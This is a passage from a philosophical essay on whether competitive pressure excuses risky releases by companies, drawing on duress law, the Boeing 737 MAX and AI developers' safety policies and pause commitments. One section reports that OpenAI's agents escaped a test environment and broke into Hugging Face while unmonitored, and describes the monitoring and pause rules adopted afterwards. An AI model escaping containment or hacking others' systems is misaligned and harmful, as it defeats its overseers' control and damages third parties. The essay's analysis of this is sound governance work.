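| Holding back wouldn't discourage others | Met, because one honest firm changes nothing | Doubtful, because the rival may be hurrying to beat Company A |
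| Holding back would unavoidably lead to worse harm to others | Not met | Met only if the more dangerous rival would probably win |

Green takes competitive pressure into account because he considers going out of business a serious harm. But he also asks for the alternatives to be weighed impartially, which is hard for a frightened board to do.

The condition about worse harm resembles the claim that a worse actor would take the company's place. But Green thinks that in Williams's story of Jim and the villagers, we must consider, as well as the worse harm, that giving in invites others to use people as agents of violence. Similarly, if critics excuse every developer who can point to a worse one, each developer has a reason to look for a worse one.

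Even if Green's conditions were easier to meet, they would not help a company whose rivals behave better than it does. Company A can't say that everyone is doing it when the rival's product carries a 0.5% risk.

### Whether a company may fight for its life

Kavka bases the company's excuse on the interests of its owners and employees. Silver and Garofalo ask whether the company could have an excuse of its own. They start from Thomas Hobbes's "state of nature", in which people have no common authority over them. Nobody there can rely on others to keep the rules, and a person who keeps them anyway makes himself "prey to others". They conclude that an agent has an excuse for breaking a norm if it has no assurance that others will respect the norms that protect it and it has to break the norm to prevent a serious setback to its vital interests.

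Most employees and managers do not meet these conditions, because the police, the courts and unemployment benefits protect them even if their employer fails. Companies might meet them, because governments stop firms from blowing up each other's factories but allow and even encourage them to drive each other out of business. Silver and Garofalo compare this to *The Hunger Games*, in which the state organises a fight to the death, and the contestants would not be safe even if the fight had rules.

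The excuse also requires a company's survival to matter morally in its own right. Silver and Garofalo take no side on this, but they note that List and Pettit deny that companies have rights, since companies can't feel anything. If List and Pettit are correct, a company cannot excuse itself by appealing to its own survival.

If a company's survival does matter, though, Silver and Garofalo would excuse wrongdoing that is necessary to avoid a substantial competitive disadvantage. They would even excuse a company for being the first in its industry to do something unethical, if moving first brings a real advantage. The main limit is that the excuse fails if a reasonable management team could have seen a less unethical strategy. The company also has to show that the market left it no alternative. That is hard to show, but Company A seems to do so when a safer rival is a month away, because it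 will go out of business unless it moves first.

An excuse that covers Company A in that situation is too broad. Silver and Garofalo mostly discuss wrongs such as pollution and exploitative outsourcing, but necessity alone is not an excuse when lives are at stake. A man who needs a new heart may be able to survive only by killing a stranger and taking hers, but that doesn't excuse him.

Their own account of excuses suggests the missing limit. Like Strawson, they think an excuse gives us a reason not to infer from a wrongful act that the agent had too little regard for the victim. If a shop owner copies competitors' misleading discounts to stay open, learning about the competition may weaken that inference. But learning that Company A added 15 expected deaths to save itself gives us more evidence that it had too little regard for its neighbours.

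Silver and Garofalo also suggest that we may be in no position to blame companies, even if they have no excuse, because we would probably do the same in their place and because we set up the competition and benefit from it. This is a fair point against a smug critic, but it only limits who may complain and doesn't make the company's behaviour any better. It is also much weaker against Company A's neighbours, who don't use the product.

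### Moral leeway in markets

It is usually wrong to ruin someone's livelihood, yet a baker may open a shop opposite another baker and put him out of business by selling better bread. Sandberg and Walsh (2026), in *Between Ethics and Economics*, call this the moral leeway of markets. They think ordinary moral norms still apply in business but are less demanding there, because competition tends to make society more prosperous.

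If the leeway covers an act, the act needs no excuse. A company might therefore say that its critics are applying the morality of friends and neighbours to a business decision.

For Sandberg and Walsh, however, this leeway depends on the state and other institutions being there to counterbalance the market and relieve its worst harms. A bankrupt baker can claim unemployment benefit, and his customers get better bread. Nothing comparable can make up for a death, and a new technology may not even have a regulator. The argument for leeway is therefore weakest when the danger is new and lethal.

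Some philosophers doubt that harm through competition deserves special treatment. Supporters of the Harm Principle, which says that society may restrict people's conduct to prevent harm to others, usually allow free trade even though it can harm people. *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?* argues that three defences of this exception fail. Even if the exception is sound, it covers losses that people suffer through buying and selling, such as a rival's lost customers, and does not extend to killing bystanders.

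### What competition does to people's choices

The cases of competitive pressure so far have been invented. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tried to measure how people respond to such pressure in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, paired them up, and told each one to act as a company racing to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Each round also paid a small amount.

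| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You choose Safe | You get 1 | You get 0.6 |
| You choose Unsafe | You get 2.4 | You get 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100. But a winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time ran half that risk.

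Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

The clearest pattern was that participants tended to copy their rivals. Suppose a participant in an average position in the race had just chosen Safe, and had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had also chosen Safe. If the rival had chosen Unsafe instead, the estimated chance would rise to about 65%.

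The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is much less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This result only just reached the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it missed that standard (p = 0.113) when the researchers left out each participant's first-round choice. A simpler analysis weakly suggested the opposite, that players who were ahead chose Unsafe more often.

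The experiment also can't isolate the effect of competition, because every participant had a rival. Choosing Unsafe paid more in each round whatever the rival did, so some participants may have chosen it for the money. They also endangered only themselves. The results are some evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking, but they don't show that people would expose strangers to a lethal risk for the same reason.

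Economic theory doesn't show that competition always makes firms behave worse either. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2022) models firms that care about both profit and the harm they do, and more competition often makes no difference to their ethics. Suppose a clinic earns $100 per patient and could attract 50 more by prescribing opioids too freely. Stronger competition makes patients readier to switch, so the clinic could now attract 200, but it also cuts the profit per patient to $25. In the model, these two effects cancel out exactly, so the clinic gains $5,000 from behaving badly in both cases.

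This result depends on flexible prices. If a regulator holds the clinic's profit at $100 per patient, competition raises the reward for bad behaviour from $5,000 to $20,000. If patients prefer careful doctors, competition under fixed prices improves behaviour instead. Dewatripont and Tirole also find that fierce competition can force non-profits and the most ethical firms to adopt the standards of the least ethical profitable firm, because they can't cut their prices further without making a loss.

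The model behind that last finding is a poor guide to how competition will affect Company A, though a company that sees itself as more careful than its rivals may recognise its own position in the finding. The model assumes that harm grows in proportion to sales, as pollution often does, whereas Company A is racing for a whole market and risking a single disaster.

### Why a cause is not yet an excuse

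If better experiments confirm that companies take more risks when they fall behind, this would help explain Company A's release, but it would not excuse it. An official is more likely to take a larger bribe, but the size of the bribe does not excuse him. Similarly, the deadline explains what Greenberg's foreman did without making it less reckless.

Pressure excuses people when we cannot fairly expect them to resist it. A clerk who gives in to a gunman has an excuse because resisting might have got her killed. An official who takes a bribe has no excuse, even if he too was under strong pressure, because refusing would only have meant giving up a gain he had no right to.

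Evidence about how people behave can still help us decide what to demand of them. If nearly everyone would give in to a certain kind of torture, it would be harsh to blame someone who did. But common behaviour isn't always excusable. Most drivers speed sometimes, but that doesn't excuse a driver who kills a child while speeding.

A company that expects competitive pressure can prepare for it, for example by giving the release decision to people whose bonuses don't depend on the launch. The more predictable the effect of the pressure is, the weaker the company's excuse that the pressure overwhelmed it.

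### Pressure the company made for itself

People who bring duress on themselves have more difficulty using it as a defence. The *Model Penal Code* denies the defence to someone who recklessly put himself in a situation where threats were likely. In one English case, a man called Sharp joined a gang of robbers who killed a sub-postmaster during an armed robbery. He said that he had wanted to pull out, but that another member had threatened to blow his head off. The Court of Appeal held that Sharp could not plead duress, because he had voluntarily joined a gang that he knew might put such pressure on him.

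The same court was more open to a man called Shepherd, who had joined a gang of shoplifters. He said they had threatened him and his family when he tried to leave. The court thought a jury should have considered whether he had known that the gang was likely to be violent. (English law later became stricter, and now asks whether such a person ought to have foreseen the risk.)

Companies can similarly differ in how far they could have foreseen the pressure. Company A is more like Shepherd if it was alone in its field when it started and a competitor appeared years later. The founders of Anthropic, by contrast, left OpenAI to start a rival developer, so they can't say the race surprised them. They may have had good reasons for joining it, but those reasons would have to justify the decision to join, since the founders accepted the pressure that followed.

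A company can also increase the pressure after entering the competition. Suppose Company A borrows $200 million and promises to repay it in the month of the launch. By then the threat of bankruptcy is real, and the directors may feel they have no choice. But they signed the loan two years earlier, when they were under no such pressure and knew the product might need more work. The pressure reduces their blame for the release, but most of the blame it removes should shift to their decision to take the loan. The company would have a better excuse if it had kept enough cash to survive a delay and something it could not have foreseen had used it up.

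Kavka adds that leaders in an industry have a special responsibility to keep to ethical standards, because others are more likely to imitate them. A leading company that sets off one of Glover's spirals is partly responsible for the pressure it later cites as an excuse.

Silver and Garofalo report the philosopher Joseph Heath's view that companies can cite competitive pressure as an excuse only if they have lobbied for rules that would have stopped them from acting wrongly. Heath's condition is reasonable because lobbying costs little compared with losing a market. A company that has spent money blocking such rules has helped sustain the pressure it is under.

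### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering replacing its 737, a 1960s design, with a completely new aircraft. Then American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, prepared to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. Boeing offered a 737 with new engines instead, and in July 2011 American ordered 260 planes from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX the following month.

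The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing's manuals did not explain MCAS to pilots. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading led MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air MAX repeatedly until it crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, a second MAX crashed in a similar way in Ethiopia, killing 157.

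Some people at Boeing had seen signs of danger. According to a September 2020 report by a US House committee, a test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 an employee asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. When its chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, came across the change in a simulator in 2016, he told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators.

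This is weak evidence that the executives who approved the plane knew of a serious risk before the first crash. The case is much stronger afterwards, because Boeing then knew that one bad reading could set off MCAS, and the US aviation regulator estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Boeing worked on new software, but the planes kept flying until after the second crash.

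The House committee listed the financial pressure to compete with the A320neo among the causes of the disaster. It also blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions about how pilots would react, its concealment of information, and weak oversight by the regulator. Indonesian investigators found nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including maintenance and cockpit errors.

Prosecutors charged Boeing with deception, not with causing the deaths. In January 2021, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the regulator about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Forkner, of fraud the following year. In 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The department then settled with Boeing again, and in November 2025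 the same judge dismissed the charge at the department's request. That month, a jury in Chicago awarded more than $28 million to the family of one of the Ethiopian crash victims in a civil case where Boeing had accepted responsibility for the crash.

Competition explains much of Boeing's decision to put new engines on an old design, but that decision was not obviously wrong. The serious wrongs were letting MCAS rely on one sensor and withholding information about the system from pilots and regulators. Boeing's survival was not at stake when it chose the MAX, since it made about $4 billion in 2011 and still had more than 2,000 older 737s to deliver. It also had a safer way to compete. After regulators grounded the MAX, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, and airlines kept buying the plane.

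Boeing had also created some of the pressure itself. It told airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training for the MAX, and promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots did need it. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more training and a harder certification. By then Boeing had a financial reason not to tell pilots about the software, but that reason came from a sales promise that Airbus had not forced it to make.

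## What an organisation owes people if it goes ahead

Suppose the rival has a 60% chance of launching its 4% product within three months. Company A then makes people safer by releasing now, so it has a justification. But it can't carry on as usual afterwards. Wisor thought that taking a worse actor's place creates further duties, and a critic can work out most of them from the company's own argument.

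Company A admits that its release is dangerous and defends it only on the grounds that a rival's more dangerous release is coming. That defence justifies only the risks that the rival forces on the company, so the company must keep its own risk as low as the competition allows. It must also avoid making the rival hurry, because that would add to the danger it claims to reduce.

Company A should also help to end the race. Imagine a hiker who breaks into a locked cabin to survive a blizzard. She has done nothing wrong, but if the cabin has a working phone, she should call for help rather than stay for a month eating the owner's food. Company A's neighbours are in danger for as long as the race lasts. If the company could help to end it and doesn't, it is prolonging its own emergency while they bear the risk.

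### Precautions that the race leaves room for

A rival's launch can explain why Company A won't wait three months, but not why it skips a precaution that takes no time. Suppose a better alarm system, ready by launch day, would cut the risk from 2% to 1.5% and prevent 5 expected deaths. At the $9.1 million per life that the Department of Transportation once used, that benefit is worth about $45 million. If the alarm costs $10 million, the company would be reckless to refuse to buy it, however close its rival is to launching.

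A short delay may also be justified. Suppose two weeks' work would bring the same improvement, and the rival has a 10% chance of launching in that time. Waiting gives a 90% chance of a 1.5% risk and a 10% chance of a 4% risk, or 1.75% overall. So the company should wait two weeks, though not three months.

Company A also still owes people the work it skipped, so it should finish that work after the launch and update or recall the products already in use. The rival gave it a reason to delay the work, not to abandon it. A critic can check what the safety engineers are doing a month after the launch. If they have all moved to the next product, the company has probably abandoned the work.

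### Avoiding a faster race

A company that wants its rivals to slow down won't time its launch to spoil theirs, and it will share safety work that they could use. It may still speed them up by being good at its work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that Anthropic faces this problem. He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which careful practices attract staff and customers, pushing other companies to copy those practices. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down of the practice that won them over. This works better for a company in the lead, he says, but leading also speeds up the whole field.

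His evidence for the good effect is mostly his own experience of recruiting, which is worth something, but outsiders can't weigh it against the acceleration, and he has an obvious interest in the answer. A company in this position should at least record which practices its rivals copied and how its launches affected their schedules.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Saunders thinks anyone in a race should write down what would make them leave it and how they would do so. Company A could promise to postpone its launch if the rival's chance of winning fell below 43%, the break-even point, or if the estimated risk from its own product rose to 4%, which would make it no safer than the rival's. It should choose these figures before the launch is near.

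The conditions are useless if nobody checks them. Saunders warns companies not to "race your own shadow" by hurrying because they assume a competitor is close behind. Even a competitor that really is close may be keeping up only by copying the leader, and so may never overtake it. He also thinks an AI company that stopped racing could keep its staff and have them make existing models more reliable instead of building more capable ones.

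AI developers publish policies on when they would stop and what happens if rivals behave badly. Early versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) committed the company to keeping its own models' risk acceptable whatever other developers did. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic had pledged to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be sure of safety. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still contains a promise to halt development in some circumstances. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, was more tentative.

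| | When the company would stop | What rivals' conduct changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | It will delay a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong case for safety, if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close | It will match competitors' overall safety if there is strong evidence that all those with such models are safe, delaying if necessary. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing |
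| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | It will halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards | It may relax its safeguards once a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable ones, subject to conditions |
| Google DeepMind, version of February 2025 | It may put release or development on hold if available safeguards aren't enough | Its own adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

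Anthropic's commitment to stop when it has a clear lead fits the competitive justification well, because a company that races only out of fear of being overtaken should stop when nobody can overtake it. But the commitment requires "clear evidence" of the lead, so Anthropic may go ahead when the evidence is unclear. Christensen put the burden of proof the other way round for arms dealers. Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is the situation companies usually cite to justify going ahead.

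Anthropic has set conditions for using competition as a defence. If it decides that the risk from the whole industry is high, and defends going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors, it must publish what it knows about them, how the comparison affected its assessment, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and one other officer can approve it.

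OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards only in response to something a rival has already done, not something it predicts a rival will do. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition is weak because a company whose safeguards leave a 3.9% risk meets it if the rival's leave 4%, so the least careful developer could lower the standard for everyone. The condition about overall risk therefore matters most, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met it.

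### OpenAI's pause

Events in the summer of 2026 tested OpenAI's promise to halt. Its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release.

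OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response to the break-in. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant amount of work involving Astra were still on hold at the time of publication. New monitoring required extra computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the activity being monitored. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

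These were real sacrifices, and OpenAI was quick to tell the public about the danger. But the pause followed an accident. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. The company had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it thought riskiest.

OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any of its models became Critical, but it announced a rewrite only after evidence had appeared that Astra might already be. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and the company released the model two days later with safeguards it considered adequate. So OpenAI was working out much of the standard in the last weeks before a major launch, when it is hardest to be strict. Late that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for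 frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework for its new practices.

Pachocki promised in early September that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". That promise goes further than asking governments to act, but he didn't say who would decide what was needed or on what evidence. OpenAI had started training a far more powerful model nine days earlier. That may have been consistent with the promise, but outsiders can't tell because the promise has no stopping condition they could check.

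### Telling people what the company believes

People can't object to a risk, prepare for it, or vote for rules against it if the company hides what it thinks. Before the launch, Company A should publish its 2% estimate, the reasons its staff disagree about it, and the fact that three more months would have cut the risk to 0.5%. It should tell legislators and customers the same thing it tells its investors.

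It should also avoid using the small risk it adds to hide a large total danger. "Our product adds little risk, given what rivals are doing" can be true even when the total danger is appalling. Anthropic has committed to saying when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add only a little to the risk from other developers. That is a good rule, and any company using the replaceability argument could easily adopt it.

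*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, accuses Anthropic of playing down the danger of AI to lawmakers. The website accompanies a book that predicts extinction from superintelligence. As evidence, it quotes testimony to Congress in which Amodei compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but can be lethal if badly designed. The complaint is partly fair. Amodei did say that the models could kill people and should have to pass safety tests. But he thinks AI developers might destroy civilisation, which nobody thinks about car makers, so a legislator who relied on the comparison would have underestimated the danger he feared.

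Companies can also silence other people. Saunders says that OpenAI used to threaten departing employees with the loss of vested shares, in some cases worth millions of dollars, if they criticised it. It kept the agreements secret from current staff and began to undo them after they became public. Anthropic now promises not to impose agreements that could stop former employees from raising safety concerns.

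Several lawsuits accuse OpenAI of failures in testing and candour. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company in California. They allege that it brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google announcement by a day, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. It told the court that he had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In 2024 the company said that it didn't cut corners on safety for the launch.

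*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, following Florida in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

If the allegation about GPT-4o is true, the competitive justification doesn't cover what OpenAI did, because launching a day before Google protected nobody from a more dangerous product. The length of a review is weaker evidence by itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, but OpenAI had also automated many of its tests. A critic needs to know which tests OpenAI dropped and what staff said about dropping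 them.

### Answering warnings

A company that goes ahead under uncertainty has to keep looking for signs that it was wrong. If an engineer warns Company A that its product is more dangerous than the board thinks, somebody with the power to postpone the launch should answer her in writing before the launch. Neglect usually leaves evidence, such as a record of managers turning down the same request several times, as they did with the warning lights for the *Herald*'s fleet.

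Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously. At least one executive who can receive these reports must be outside the control of the officer responsible for the policy, and the board hears about the reports every quarter. At least 200 employees see a full version of each risk report. OpenAI also lets employees raise concerns and ask for a summary of test results and of its safety group's recommendations. That group only advises, and the chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the decision, which the board can reverse.

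These arrangements give people a way to raise warnings. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether the companies act on them, and the best evidence would be a launch delayed because of a warning. Companies should also share warnings with rivals, who may be about to make the same mistake. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI called for common rules on reporting incidents, which it could follow before anyone requires them.

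### Supporting rules that bind everyone

If a company needs to release a technology only because of competition, a rule that slows every competitor removes that need. A company that sincerely gives this reason for releasing should want such a rule, even though the rule would bind it too.

AI developers now say they support restraints on AI development. In September 2026, Amodei called for slowing the rate at which the best models improve. Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. Pachocki wants continued development to meet mandatory safety standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Amodei's second essay proposes a law requiring risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve, including one to keep it from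 taking over its own development. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleagues accepted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

The record on actual bills is less impressive. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made the developers of the most expensive models write safety plans and follow them. It argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, and then said that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. More recently the legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of working against compulsory audits in several states. (Bores is not a neutral witness. In 2025 a political group that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped to fund announced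 that it would campaign against him.)

A company can oppose a bill without being hypocritical, since the bill may be badly drafted. Its sincerity is better judged by what it offers instead. If it objects to a state audit law, it can publish wording it would accept and tell its lobbyists and trade associations to support that. If it asks for federal rules whenever a state acts, and for international rules whenever Congress does, it probably doesn't want any rules at all. The calls for restraint in the autumn of 2026 are too recent to judge this way, but they are now specific enough that anyone can compare them with what the companies' lobbyists do next.

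### Offering to stop together

A company can offer to delay its release if its rival does the same, without waiting for a law. Suppose three more months would also cut the risk of the rival's product from 4% to 1%, and that Company A and its rival are equally likely to win the race. If both hurry, the average risk is 3%. If both wait, it is 0.75%, and neither loses its place. Company A would give up very little by making the offer, and if the rival accepted, it would prevent more than 20 expected deaths.

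A serious offer names the companies it applies to, sets a date, and specifies what evidence would satisfy the company making it. Martin thinks none of the AI companies wants to slow down without some assurance about the others. Outside evaluators could provide part of that assurance, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. Its policy also conditionally commits it to match its competitors' safety, but this requires strong evidence about every competitor with a comparable model, so one secretive developer could prevent the commitment from taking effect. An offer to two or three named rivals would be easier to accept.

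In its 2018 charter, OpenAI went further and promised to stop competing with a careful project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. Saunders thinks the promise was mostly unrealistic, though he gives OpenAI some credit for one failed attempt at an alternative to racing.

Lawyers may warn that an agreement between competitors to hold back products could break competition law. Because of that risk, a company that wants to stop will ask the government for permission to make such an agreement.

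### Paying for the harm

People who harm others for a good reason often still have to compensate them. In 1905 the crew of a steamship kept it tied to a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, during a violent storm, and the waves drove it against the dock. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the state's supreme court accepted that leaving would have been foolish, but held that the shipowner owed the dock's owner $500 because it had saved its ship at somebody else's expense. Company A would be in a similar position if the disaster happened, even if it had been right to release.

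The company could not afford to pay, though. At $9.1 million each, 1,000 deaths come to $9.1 billion, and a company worth $1 billion would go bankrupt and leave the families with a small share of that. So it has to arrange the money beforehand, through insurance or a fund that the whole industry pays into. American nuclear power companies have to do both. Before the insurer's own costs, fair cover would cost $182 million for a 2% risk and about $46 million for a 0.5% risk, so the company would bear some of the cost of the danger it was creating. A company that neglects this duty is easy to spot, because it puts the product in a subsidiary with no assets or lobbies for immunity from lawsuits.

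Payment can compensate the families of people killed by a release, but not the dead themselves, and it can't make an unjustified release acceptable. Developers who fear human extinction can't promise to compensate anyone for it, so they have to rely on preventing it. They can still pay for smaller harms, such as the damage their AI agents cause by breaking into another company's systems.

### Whether restraint hands the field to worse actors

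Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge to pause is also the main objection to these duties. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told *Time* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

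The objection applies mainly to long delays. A company can publish its estimates, answer its engineers, support a bill and make a conditional offer without losing its lead. Precautions do cost money that a careless rival can spend elsewhere, and careless firms don't always fail. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years and is still one of the world's largest car makers. But the competitive justification already allows for this, because it requires a delay only when waiting would make people safer given the rival's likely response.

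The evidence from 2026 suggests that companies can bear short delays. OpenAI released Astra within a month of announcing that the model might be Critical. On 30 November Anthropic put off its next model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), but we can't infer the effect of a year's delay from one rise in the share price. Investors may also prefer a careful company to a slower industry, since AI stocks fell in September after the leaders' joint call for restraint.

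Dropping a promise does harm of its own. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which was also critical at first, points out that the company didn't weaken any safeguard already in place. Withdrawing a promise openly is certainly better than breaking it in secret. But Anthropic concedes in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it pauses and others don't, had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice, and rivals now have less reason to believe its next one, which matters a great deal because the company hopes to stop the race by agreement.

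Outsiders will be able to check Anthropic's conduct against what it has said about the six-week delay. Amodei said that he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That condition has a date and concerns Anthropic's own work. If a rival launches in December and Anthropic then releases its model with the work unfinished, Anthropic will need to explain what the rival's launch changed.

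## Dividing responsibility among leaders, staff, investors, rivals and governments

Suppose Company A releases too early, without a good enough reason, and the disaster kills 1,000 people. Somebody must be to blame for such a reckless decision, even if everyone involved has a truthful excuse. The chief executive points out that the board approved the date. The directors relied on the safety team, the safety team only gave advice, and the engineers believe somebody else would have written the same code. The investors never discussed safety, the rival broke no law, and the government was waiting for other governments to act.

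When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. For example, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after sailing with its bow doors open. The crewman who should have closed them was asleep in his cabin. The officer in charge of loading left the car deck without making sure they were shut. The captain assumed they were because nobody had told him otherwise. Managers ashore had refused to fit a warning light. Any of these people could have prevented the disaster, so each could blame the others.

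### Who is to blame when many people contribute

One answer is to blame the organisation, if it is the kind of group that can act as one agent. Pettit argues that if we didn't hold such groups responsible, people could organise themselves so that their group does terrible things and no one is responsible. Blaming the company fits the *Herald* case, because much of the fault lay in how the company ran its ships. But a company can't go to prison, and a fine may fall on shareholders who knew nothing. Blaming the company also doesn't help an engineer decide whether to keep working there.

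Another answer is to blame each person for the difference she made, but this can have the absurd result that nobody on a board is to blame for its decision. Suppose all three of Company A's directors vote to release. Any one of them could have voted no without changing the result, so each can truthfully say that her vote made no difference. The test works better when applied before the vote. If a director thinks each colleague has an even chance of voting yes, there is a 50% chance that they will split and her vote will decide. Releasing early adds 15 expected deaths, so her yes adds 7.5 on average. But if she is certain that both colleagues will vote yes, her vote adds none. The test would therefore clear every director on a board where each was certain that the others would vote yes.

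The philosopher Christopher Kutz avoids this result in his book *Complicity* (2000), using the example of the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, when more than a thousand aircraft set fire to the city. Dresden would still have burned if any one crew had stayed at home. Kutz holds the crews accountable anyway, because each knowingly did its part in a shared plan to destroy the city. In his view, a person is accountable for what a group does if she intentionally takes part in it, whether or not her own part changes the outcome.

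Gardner disagrees, arguing in *Complicity and Causality* that nobody can take part in someone else's wrong without helping to cause it. The disagreement matters less here than it seems, because a contribution can be causal without being decisive. A crew that bombs a city helps to cause the fire even if the city would have burned without its bombs.

It seems best to use Kutz's test to decide who took part in a release, and then to judge how much blame each person deserves by what she knew, what she wanted, and how much she could have changed. The cleaner at Company A's offices knows about the launch but takes no part in it. A junior engineer does take part, though she may deserve very little blame.

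### Why a rival's guilt doesn't reduce one's own

The rival's share of blame for a disaster does not reduce Company A's, although people often talk as if there were a fixed amount to divide. Compensation is a fixed amount, so if the families are owed $9.1 billion and the rival pays half, Company A has only half left to pay. If blame were divided in the same way, a murderer with an accomplice would be only half as guilty as one who acted alone, and each of Glover's hundred bandits would be nearly innocent.

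Other people's conduct can affect how much blame someone deserves, but only by changing what that person knew or could have done. If a supplier faked its test results, Company A is less to blame for trusting them, but its blame would be reduced just as much if the supplier had made an innocent mistake. Pressure from the rival's launch may also partly excuse Company A, whether or not the rival was wrong to launch.

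### Leaders and investors

Leaders are usually the most to blame for a reckless release, because they choose the date and can change it. In his November essay, Amodei says he thinks the size of the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts his optimism about AI more than he argues for it. But if Amodei is right that builders control much of the risk, their leaders can't treat a disaster as bad luck.

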